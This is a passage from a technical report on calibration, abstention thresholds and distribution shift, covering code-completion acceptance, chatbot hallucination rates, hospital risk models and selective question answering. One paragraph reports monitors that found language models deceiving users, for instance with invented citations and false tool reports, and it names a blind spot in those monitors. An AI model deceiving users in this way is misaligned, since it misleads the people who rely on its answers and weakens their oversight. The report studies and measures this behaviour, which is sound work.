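A skill score can be near zero because the confidence contains almost no information about which suggestions people accept, or because the calibrator's errors cancel out the benefit of the information it does contain. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, from the first section, helps distinguish these cases.

On the logs, the recalibrated Brier score was about 0.003 higher than the baseline's, so the reliability term (squared calibration error) must have exceeded the resolution term by about that much. An average gap of 0.092 means the reliability term was at least 0.092², or 0.0085, so resolution was at least about 0.0055, or 3% of the baseline's score. The largest gap in any bin was 0.465, so resolution was at most about 21% of the baseline's score. Both limits are rough because binning adds small errors.

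So a calibrator fitted on a sample of the logs could have had a skill score of at least about 0.03. This means that part of the failure comes from fitting the calibrator to something other than acceptance.

The paper also reports a skill score of −0.698 for the recalibrated confidence on the curated examples, which would mean that it did far worse than a constant prediction even there. This score deserves little weight because it conflicts with the paper's other figures. With an ECE of 0.041 and a largest gap of 0.368, calibration errors can raise the Brier score at most about 0.015 above the constant's 0.134, but the paper reports 0.228 for the recalibrated confidence. Perhaps the constant was scored against the graded similarity and the recalibrated confidence against a yes-or-no version of that similarity.

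### Two changes at once

The logs differed from the curated examples in both the inputs and the outcome measured. The team made the curated examples by cutting lines out of existing code, so the model's input included the code after the gap. Programmers want suggestions for code they are still writing, when the next part may not exist yet. The outcome also changed, from whether a suggestion resembled the hidden code to whether it was accepted.

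Suppose that at some confidence level, 50% of the curated suggestions match the hidden code, while programmers accept 30% of the logged ones. The 20-percentage-point drop could come entirely from harder requests, or entirely from programmers dismissing suggestions that match what they then type themselves. The study's results fit either explanation, or a mixture.

To separate the two effects, researchers could score each logged suggestion against the code the programmer went on to write, using the same method as for the curated examples. Comparing this score with the curated one would show the effect of the new inputs, and comparing it with acceptance on the same suggestions would show the effect of the new outcome.

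A difference in the success rate could account for much of the remaining error. If the recalibrated confidence was too high at every level, it averaged about 0.35 on the logs, nine percentage points above the acceptance rate. Changing the calibrator's constant would correct that average and requires only knowing how often people accept suggestions. The study doesn't include a test of this change.

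The model may also have changed slightly. Koohestani and colleagues identify it as the published Mellum-4b. According to *Mellum* (2025), however, JetBrains' production models have historically been similar to the published family but trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

### Updating the calibrator for each programmer

Programmers differ in what they accept, and the same person may be pickier at work than on a hobby project. The team therefore gave each programmer a calibrator that started as a copy of the general one. It predicted the outcomes of a batch of suggestions shown to that programmer. The team scored those predictions, updated the calibrator with the actual outcomes and moved on to the next batch. They also tried a separate calibrator for each combination of programmer and project.

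| Amount of activity | Per programmer: ECE / skill score | Per programmer and project: ECE / skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.070 / 0.009 | 0.095 / −0.040 |
| Average | 0.066 / 0.016 | 0.072 / 0.003 |
| High | 0.065 / 0.024 | 0.065 / 0.012 |
| All | 0.066 / 0.020 | 0.068 / 0.013 |

Both versions had a small positive skill score overall. A score of 0.020 means that the Brier score was 2% lower than the baseline's. The scores varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.107 around that average, so a large share of programmers probably had a negative score. The logs hold about 33 suggestions per device on average, so splitting them by project leaves little data to learn from.

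These figures aren't directly comparable with the general calibrator's. Its 0.092 and −0.015 were calculated over all suggestions pooled, while the new figures are averages over people, so light and heavy users count equally. The baseline is also harder to beat here, because it too updates its estimate of the acceptance rate after every batch. A positive score against it means that confidence adds information beyond the recent average acceptance rate.

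The improvement may have little to do with personal habits. The new calibrators learned from acceptance, whereas the general one learned only from matches with hidden code. Fitting a single calibrator on everyone's acceptance data would show how much of the gain comes from learning the right outcome and how much from adapting to each person. Koohestani and colleagues report no such calibrator, so their conclusion that most of the benefit comes from adapting to the user remains uncertain.

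### Does acceptance tell us whether the code was right?

A programmer may dismiss a correct suggestion because they have thought of a better way to write it, or accept a faulty one and fix it later. Koohestani and colleagues name both as threats to their results. How much they matter depends on how often each happens, which can't be determined from the logs.

If programmers accept 40% of correct suggestions and 5% of incorrect ones, an overall acceptance rate of 26% means that 60% of the suggestions were correct. If they accept 80% of correct suggestions and 10% of incorrect ones, the same overall rate means that only 23% were correct.

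If Mellum's raw confidence was too high at every level, it averaged about 0.56 on the logs, thirty points above the acceptance rate. That average would be slightly underconfident about correctness if 60% of the suggestions were correct, but overconfident by 33 points if only 23% were. The study therefore can't show whether Mellum is overconfident about its code.

Ranking has the same problem. If confidence is highest on short, obvious completions, people might dismiss many of them because typing the code is just as quick. The model's confidence would then rank correct code above incorrect code quite well but still predict acceptance badly. The paper also mentions that when there are several good ways to write a line, the model splits its token probabilities among them, so confidence can be low even for a good suggestion.

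Earlier research supports the view that correctness is easier to predict than acceptance. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), Spiess, Gros and colleagues studied how models complete code, write whole functions and repair code, and judged the output by criteria such as an exact match with reference code. Koohestani and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that earlier work on predicting whether code passes its tests reported higher skill scores than they found for acceptance. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to predicting acceptance instead of correctness.

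Acceptance is the relevant outcome when deciding whether an editor should interrupt someone with a suggestion, because that depends on whether they will want it. *Mellum* uses the acceptance rate as one of two main measures of quality, along with the share of all code that people write with the help of completion. Its results, from a very large number of real decisions, are direct evidence that average token probability helps very little in predicting acceptance. Assessing confidence as a warning of possible bugs would require a different outcome, such as whether the code passed its tests or needed a fix within a month.

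Koohestani and colleagues also asked 153 professional developers about showing such a signal in the editor. Two designs that used coloured marks instead of numbers each received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. In interviews, developers said a score alone would not be enough to decide whether to accept code, and they asked for reasons.

The study covers one small model and three programming languages, so larger models may give different results. It is the only large test of its kind, and the team believes nobody had previously measured how well a model's confidence predicts whether users accept code.

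### Error rates on prompts like those in ChatGPT

For chatbots, the closest published evidence is about accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, gives error rates for SimpleQA and for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. It compares the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o. The last two rows of the table come from the chart OpenAI published with the report.

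| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions answered wrongly, no web access | 46% | 40% | 52% | 47% |
| Incorrect claims on ChatGPT-like prompts, with browsing | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses to those prompts with a major incorrect claim | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The SimpleQA error rate fell by 13% in relative terms from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, mostly because the new model declined to answer more often. The share of incorrect claims on ChatGPT-like prompts fell by 65%. Someone who judged the new model by SimpleQA alone would have expected a much smaller improvement for users. SimpleQA also understated the improvement in gpt-5-main, whose error rate fell by about 10% on SimpleQA while its share of incorrect claims fell by 26%.

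The two tests differ in at least four ways:

- **Browsing.** On SimpleQA the models had to rely on memory. On the ChatGPT-like prompts they could look things up.
- **Difficulty.** SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one earlier OpenAI model got wrong, while ChatGPT users also ask easy ones.
- **What counts as one error.** A SimpleQA question has one short answer. A ChatGPT response makes several claims, and OpenAI counted the share of claims that were wrong.
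- **The grader.** SimpleQA has a fixed answer key. For the other prompts, a language model with web access looked for errors, and its verdicts on claims agreed with human ones 75% of the time.

Browsing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. OpenAI also tested the models without browsing on public prompts that ask for long factual answers, such as biographies of well-known people, and gpt-5-thinking still made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. The two models answered almost the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly, so memory for short, obscure facts had barely improved. gpt-5-thinking may be better at leaving out claims it is unsure of, which it can do in a long answer but not when asked for a single date or name. OpenAI's figures don't test that explanation directly.

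The choice of unit also changes how large the improvement looks. OpenAI reports an average of 7.7 correct claims per response for o3 and 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking. Combined with the shares of incorrect claims, these averages imply roughly 1.1 incorrect claims per response for o3 and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking. Most of these must be minor, because only 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's contained a major one.

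None of these figures measures calibration, since OpenAI didn't report how confident the models were in their claims. Suppose both reasoning models had a confidence of 0.95 in every claim. The older model, which was right on 87.3% of its claims, would be overconfident by almost eight percentage points. The newer one, which was right on 95.5%, would be almost perfectly calibrated without having become any better at judging its own answers. If its confidence had also risen, to 0.99, it would be overconfident by 3.5 points.

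On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was right on about 58% of the questions it attempted. To be calibrated on both tests, its average confidence would have to be almost 38 points higher on claims in ChatGPT-like conversations than on SimpleQA answers. If a correction fitted on SimpleQA lowered every confidence score by a large amount, it could make the model badly underconfident for ordinary users.

### What later system cards measure

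OpenAI repeated the test on representative prompts for GPT-5.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, December 2025) reports that the new model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. OpenAI reported a larger improvement in its announcement of the model, where responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries. That comparison used a search tool and maximum reasoning effort, a setting most people don't use with either model.

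The same report comes closer than any of the others to measuring confidence. OpenAI ran automated monitors over live traffic from before the release to look for deception, which it defines as a mismatch between what the model tells the user and its own reasoning or actions. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. This includes final answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them, but OpenAI doesn't report them separately from other categories, such as invented citations and false reports about tools. The monitors also compared answers with the model's reasoning and not with the facts, so they would miss a wrong answer if the reasoning was equally confident.

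For the hallucination test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched to conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The company says these conversations are meant to be especially error-prone and don't represent all traffic. Individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

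OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also uses flagged conversations. It reports substantially fewer errors than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns against treating these error rates as the rates in real use. So the hallucination results for the newest models can't be compared with the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking.

Flagged conversations have the same bias as a benchmark made of questions that earlier models failed. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed. A study of overconfidence would most need to include confident wrong answers on subjects people don't know, but people are less likely to question those answers.

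### Hospital risk models

Hospitals have long used statistical models to estimate a patient's risk of a complication, and researchers can compare those estimates with what later happened. In medicine, how well a model ranks patients by risk is usually called discrimination. Two well-known studies show that discrimination and calibration can behave differently.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model through Epic, which makes patient-record software. The team applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the team examined,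 the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

All of those numbers concern discrimination. The paper examined calibration separately and found that it was poor as well.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models that predict sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. They used records from US hospitals for military veterans and tested the models on patients from the following nine years. All seven remained able to distinguish patients who developed kidney damage from those who didn't, but their calibration got worse because they increasingly overestimated the risk. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

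The growing overestimates were closely linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred, which resembles label shift. The team built these models for research, so doctors weren't acting on the predictions, but the shift came from nine years of ordinary changes in patients and care. A hospital that monitored only AUROC over those years would not have seen that the predicted risks were drifting too high.

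## Does withholding low-confidence answers still work when the inputs change?

When the inputs change, withholding low-confidence answers can fail in two ways. Answers at a given confidence can be right less often than they were on the benchmark, so the same threshold lets through more errors. Or confidence can stop separating right answers from wrong ones, in which case no threshold will help.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

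C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should abstain in two papers, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970. His rule, which Ortiz (2026) summarises in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, sets a confidence threshold according to the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_w$ and an abstention costs $C_a$. An answer with probability $c$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_w$, so the system should answer if

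$$c \ge 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_w}.$$

If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an abstention, the threshold is 0.9.

The largest class probability is the best score to use here if the classifier is calibrated, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. If it isn't, the rule can allow answers that are worse than abstaining. For example, the model with 1,000 answers in the first section was right on only 80% of the answers it gave with 0.9 confidence, so each of those answers would have twice the expected loss of abstaining.

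In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that these costs are often hard to set, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead use the risk-coverage curve, which El-Yaniv and Wiener set out in 2010. To draw it, one sorts a model's answers by confidence, accepts them starting with the most confident, and plots the error rate among the accepted answers (selective risk) against the share accepted (coverage).

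The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Recalibrating the model from the first section leaves its curve unchanged, but the number of answers that pass a threshold of 0.9 falls from 600 to zero.

Ranking the same answers better can lower the error rate among those that are kept. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked one ImageNet classifier's answers by the probability of the chosen class, and again by how much that probability varied when they switched off random parts of the network. Among the top-ranked 60% of answers, the error rate was 10% when ranked by probability and over 20% when ranked by variation.

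*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One can set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or set the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Fixing the coverage suits an office whose staff can take a set number of cases a day. It is also easy to maintain after the inputs change, because the system can answer the 60% of each day's questions on which it is most confident, but nothing then limits the error rate.

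Keeping the error rate down requires labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures to choose a confidence threshold for a classifier with an overall error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of a separate set of test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

This method doesn't need calibrated confidence. The threshold could be 0.97 or 12.4, as long as answers above it are right as often later as they were in the labelled sample. The proof behind the method assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution. (Some newer methods try to certify a limit on selective risk under weaker assumptions.)

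### A threshold that doesn't carry over

Suppose a developer picks a confidence threshold at which a system answers 60% of benchmark questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong. In deployment, 400 of every 1,000 questions resemble the benchmark, and the system's answer and error rates on them stay the same. The other 600 are unfamiliar. The system is less confident on these and answers only 40% of them, but 30% of those answers are wrong.

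| Questions | Number | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 400 | 240 | 12 | 60% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar | 600 | 240 | 72 | 40% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 480 | 84 | 48% | 17.5% |

The error rate is 3.5 times what the developer expected. Coverage has dropped from 60% to 48%, so someone who tracks only the abstention rate might conclude that the system is withholding enough answers to the new questions.

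If the developer could recognise unfamiliar questions, refusing them all would bring the error rate back to 5%, but coverage would drop to 24% and users would lose 168 right answers. Raising the threshold might lose fewer right answers, but only if the system's right answers to unfamiliar questions tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. If they don't, about 30% of its answers to unfamiliar questions will be wrong at any threshold.

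### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one stream

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran what they believe was the first experiment of this kind on language. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are always word-for-word excerpts from a given Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on even mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other sets in the same format, which used news articles, web snippets or other kinds of question. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but between 18% and 48% on the other sets.

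The simplest method used the model's own probability for its answer as the confidence. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 45% of answers to questions from unfamiliar datasets were. The model was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident elsewhere. The underconfidence came from the grading, since SQuAD lists one correct answer per training question but several per test question. With only one answer accepted in testing, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other datasets.

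The team also trained a second, much simpler model, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Unlike Platt or temperature scaling, it uses more than the confidence score. It is a random forest with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. It can therefore treat two answers with the same top probability differently, which the homework helper's recalibration function could not do for algebra and calculus.

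One version of the calibrator learned from SQuAD only. Another learned from equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of the other sets, always a different one from the set in the test. These are the average results over all 20 pairings of training and test sets:

| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
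| BERT's probability, after also training BERT on the other set | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and the other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's accuracy of 59.9% on the mixed questions. With a perfect ranking, the system would accept all the correct answers first, then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of those accepted, which gives 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%. Even the better calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between the result from BERT's probability and this limit.

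These figures measure how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, because the team chose each threshold on the test mixture to reach the stated accuracy. A developer who had to set the threshold before seeing the mixture would have done worse. BERT reaches 80% accuracy on SQuAD without abstaining, so a developer aiming for 80% there would have let it answer every question. On the mixture, it would then have been right 60% of the time.

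The overall accuracy of 80% also hides a large difference between the two kinds of question. When BERT's own probability was used to decide which answers to accept, 92% of the accepted answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 58% of those to unfamiliar questions. The calibrator raised the second figure only to 60%. It increased coverage mostly by accepting more answers to SQuAD questions.

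When Kamath and colleagues varied the proportions of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the calibrator's advantage over BERT's probability nearly vanished if all the questions came from one source. BERT was still overconfident when every question was unfamiliar, but this affected all the answers, so it barely affected their ranking. When the two sources are mixed and share one threshold, their different calibration errors become ranking errors. For example, an answer to an unfamiliar question at 0.65 ranks above an answer to a SQuAD question at 0.6, even though the SQuAD answer is much more likely to be right.

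Passage length helps the calibrator tell the sources apart, and without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. But recognising the source was not enough. A calibrator that predicted only whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that prediction as its confidence, reached 37.9% coverage, because it rejected unfamiliar questions that BERT could answer and couldn't tell BERT's right answers from its wrong ones within SQuAD.

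How much the calibrator helped also depended on which other dataset it had seen. Examples from TriviaQA helped on SearchQA and vice versa, as both use web snippets. No dataset helped much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the developers had labelled examples from the new source, training BERT on them worked better than training a calibrator. Averaging BERT's probability over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off took more computation but needed no unfamiliar data, and it let BERT answer 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy.

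Some answers were wrongly counted as errors. The team read 100 of the most confident mistakes on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternatives to the expected answer or differed from it only in where the quoted text began or ended. For HotpotQA, the share was 34%. The true selective risk was therefore lower than reported, but the size of the difference is unknown because the most confident mistakes are not typical of the rest.

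Low confidence was also a poor sign that a question had no answer. On a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, treating every low-confidence question as unanswerable scored 53% with BERT's probability and 54% with the calibrator. Always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 49%.

### Specialist medical questions

BERT's confidence remained useful within each source. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a language model's confidence did not. The study tested whether confidence can show when a model should look up documents before answering a medical question. That decision differs from abstaining, but both rely on confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones.

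The model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets. Its confidence was the difference in probability between its two favourite options.

| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy when it always looked up documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 72.2% | 0.781 | 74.6% |
| Health and biology (from MMLU-Pro) | 80.8% | 0.891 | 79.4% |
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA) | 14.8% | 0.506 | 26.0% |

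The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.506 on the specialist questions, so abstaining would be close to useless. About 85% of its answers would probably be wrong whether it answered all the questions or only the half on which it was most confident. Documents helped most on these questions, but using a confidence threshold to decide when to look them up never did better than looking them up every time.

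As on GPQA, lucky guesses explain some of the drop in AUROC. With ten options per question, a model that knew about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 14.8% right, and its AUROC would be 0.68 at most. The measured AUROC of 0.506 is clearly lower, even though an estimate based on 74 right answers could easily be off by 0.07.

Guessing explains much less for stronger models. The team asked five of them to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. On the specialist questions, Qwen3.7-Plus was right 57.5% of the time with an AUROC of 0.614, while the same calculation puts its maximum at about 0.96. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 41% of the time with an AUROC of 0.408, so its right answers tended to have slightly lower confidence than its wrong ones. The other three models had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54.

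Difficulty may not be the only cause, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 also had AUROCs near 0.5 on the licensing exam (0.542 and 0.461). Both figures are very uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight exam questions wrong, and with so few wrong answers an AUROC can be off by 0.2. For the paper's main model, the AUROC of the same confidence score also varies, from 0.506 in the main results to 0.45 in another comparison and 0.391 on a subset of 200 specialist questions. In all three cases, the score was of no use for finding right answers.

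The team tried five corrections to the scores, but none helped. The best AUROC on the specialist questions was 0.507. One correction estimated how much each question resembled the licensing exam. This estimate distinguished specialist questions from exam questions, but not questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

A threshold could still be useful if exam and specialist questions arrived together. If the model is much less confident on specialist questions, a threshold would rightly withhold most of its specialist answers. An AUROC calculated only on the specialist set can't show whether this happens. Kamath and colleagues found the reverse problem, where confidence ranked answers reasonably well within each source but poorly across sources, so the ranking needs checking both within and across sources.

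### Video with missing frames

A threshold can also keep working when the inputs change. Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, each with five options and up to 18 frames from a short video. The model stated its confidence with each answer. With no threshold, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. At a threshold of 0.71, it answered 63.7% of the questions and got 9.4% of those wrong.

Ortiz then removed evidence by giving the model only six frames, or six frames taken from one half of the video:

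| Frames | Errors with no threshold | Errors at 0.71 | Coverage at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 9.4% | 63.7% |
| Six, from the whole video | 27.4% | 9.3% | 53.7% |
| Six, from the first half | 25.7% | 8.9% | 52.3% |
| Six, from the second half | 25.3% | 10.3% | 51.7% |

The shift lowered coverage but hardly changed the error rate among accepted answers. A developer who had chosen a threshold of 0.71 to keep errors below 10% would have been close to that target in every case.

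Ortiz nevertheless calls this a failure. The model lost two thirds of its frames, but its median confidence stayed at 0.9 and its average fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. Ortiz thinks confidence should reflect how much evidence the model has, so it should have fallen much more. In one example, the remaining frames no longer showed how one dog was holding another down, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70.

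But accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, so a drop of about three percentage points in confidence was roughly appropriate. Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, and Ortiz acknowledges that losing two thirds of them doesn't mean losing two thirds of the relevant information. If confidence had fallen in proportion to the number of frames, the model would have become badly underconfident.

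The model's token probabilities, which he measured with a separate prompt, give his argument more support. When the model saw frames from only the first half, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

The error rate was stable overall, but not within each type of question. With six frames from the whole video, the model still answered 81 of the 100 descriptive questions, such as who or what is in the picture, but its errors on them rose from 6 to 11. On questions about the order of events, it answered 40 instead of 53, and its errors fell from 9 to 3. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions about either type, but a user who asked only descriptive questions might have seen more errors get past the threshold.

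### When abstention makes a group worse off

People also differ in ways that a single threshold can't accommodate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested classifiers on five data sets in which some feature usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because they may not have been treated yet.

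Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five data sets, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited much less or not at all:

- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On the X-rays, on online comments and on pictures of birds, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the threshold increased.
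- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photos of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell. The more confident the classifier was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

To explain this, the paper combines confidence and correctness into one number, the margin, which is the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0 and can exceed 1, and a confidence of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. At a threshold of 1, the system abstains on everyone whose margin is between −1 and 1.

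Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve centred on −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right on only 31% of this group. Its wrong answers outnumber its right ones by 2.7 to 1 at a confidence of 1 and by 7.4 to 1 at a confidence of 2, so a higher threshold leaves a larger share of errors. For a group whose margins centre on a positive number, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more and more as confidence increases. Put the two together, with 90% of people in a majority whose margins centre on 1:

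| Group | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority (10%) | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Everyone | 79% | 90% | 51% |

Jones and colleagues prove the general version for margin distributions that are symmetric and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function curves downwards up to the mean. (Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves are examples.) For these distributions, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if accuracy with no threshold is at least 50%, and steadily decreases it otherwise. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The theorem doesn't cover lopsided distributions, such as those of the worst groups in the X-ray and bird data, where accuracy started above 50% but rose and then fell.

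A group can also fall further behind the others even when abstention raises its accuracy. The paper compares each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spreads them across the groups without favouring any. The real classifiers were less accurate on the worst group than the hypothetical ones. The paper proves that this always happens if the worst group's margins follow the same log-concave distribution as the other groups' margins, but shifted towards zero or below.

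A change in the mix of users can therefore ruin a threshold, even if accuracy and confidence within each group stay the same. If the minority in the table grew from 10% to 50% of users, the error rate among accepted answers would rise from 10% to 37%, while coverage would fall only from 51% to 45%.

As a remedy, the team trained classifiers to do as well as possible on their worst group. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and raising the confidence threshold then improved it in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

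Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that withholding low-confidence answers can also worsen predictions for some groups when a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. They argue that lowering coverage should improve predictions for every group, and prove that it will if the model's features already contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust a trained classifier to meet limits on both abstention and unequal treatment. The adjustment needs only unlabelled examples, so it would be comparatively easy to repeat after the population changes, but the result's accuracy still depends on the original classifier.

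Unequal abstention is a separate concern from unequal accuracy. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups. If uncertain cases are handed to people, members of these groups would have to wait for a human decision more often, and whether that hurts them depends on how good the human decisions are. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes settling cases from small groups by looking at the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only if the data rule out every consistent prediction. This avoids many abstentions for small groups, but it assumes that they resemble the larger groups.

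### What abstention costs

A threshold withholds right answers along with wrong ones. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, BERT had the right answer to 59.9% of the mixed questions. When its own probability served as the confidence and the threshold gave 80% accuracy, it answered only 38.6% of the questions correctly, so the threshold withheld more than a third of its right answers. With the better calibrator, the threshold withheld about a quarter of them.

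Ortiz's threshold of 0.71 prevented 52 errors and withheld 53 right answers when the model had all its frames. With six frames from the whole video, it prevented 65 errors and withheld 66 right answers. By Chow's reasoning, the threshold is worth using in both cases if an abstention is less than about half as bad as an error. That may be true of medical advice, but perhaps not of a question about a home video.

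If a person takes over the withheld cases, their time and mistakes also count. Suppose staff take over from the system that answered 60% of benchmark questions with 5% errors, and they get 10% of their cases wrong. Under benchmark conditions, they receive 400 of every 1,000 questions, and the system's 30 errors plus their 40 give a total error rate of 7%. After the unfamiliar questions arrive, they receive 520, which is 30% more work, and the errors rise to 84 plus 52, or 13.6%. The staff's error rate may also rise, because they have less time for each question and a larger share of the questions are unfamiliar. Jones and colleagues leave staff time and mistakes to future work.

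When a model declines a question, a stronger model can take over instead of a person. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or pass it on. Without this training, the models tended to overestimate what they could do. The team reports that the training also worked on unfamiliar question sets.

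A model can pass on about the right number of questions and still choose the wrong ones. One model, trained on mathematics with explanations written by a stronger model, could solve 81.8% of the questions and kept 82.4%. But only 79.0% of its decisions to keep or pass were right, so it would have done slightly better by keeping every question. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

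Some of the training methods also damaged the models' ability to solve problems. Models trained to output only the decision kept, on average, about a third of their original performance on mathematics, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept all of it. The team counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a model could correctly keep a question that it gets wrong four times out of five.

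## Do language models say "I don't know" when they should?

In most experiments on selective prediction, a developer sets a confidence threshold and the system withholds every answer below it. In chatbots, the model itself usually generates either an answer or "I don't know", and training can make that reply more or less likely, like any other text. A developer can raise a threshold quickly, but can change when the model replies "I don't know" only by rewording its instructions or retraining it.

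*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applied an external abstention threshold to scientific reasoning. A language model broke each claim or question into conditions that had to hold. A separate model estimated how strongly sentences from the evidence supported or contradicted each condition, and fixed rules converted these estimates into a verdict, such as "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". The system's confidence was the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, and it abstained if this fell below the threshold. Across six language models and two benchmarks, accuracy varied only modestly, while abstaining cut the error rate substantially when the system still answered a moderate share of cases.

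"Not enough information" is a verdict about the evidence, whereas abstention reflects the system's low confidence in its verdict. The confidence formula doesn't fully separate the two. If no sentence supports or contradicts any condition, the gaps are small and confidence is low, so the system tends to withhold "not enough information" even when it is the right verdict.

Some questions to chatbots also can't be answered by anyone, while others have answers that a particular model may not know. If a dog's medicine is prescribed per kilogram and the owner hasn't given the dog's weight, nobody can work out the dose, so every model should decline to name one, however much it knows. The year of an obscure treaty is on record, so a model should decline to give it only if it is likely to be wrong. A model that learns more history should therefore decline fewer such questions.

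### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

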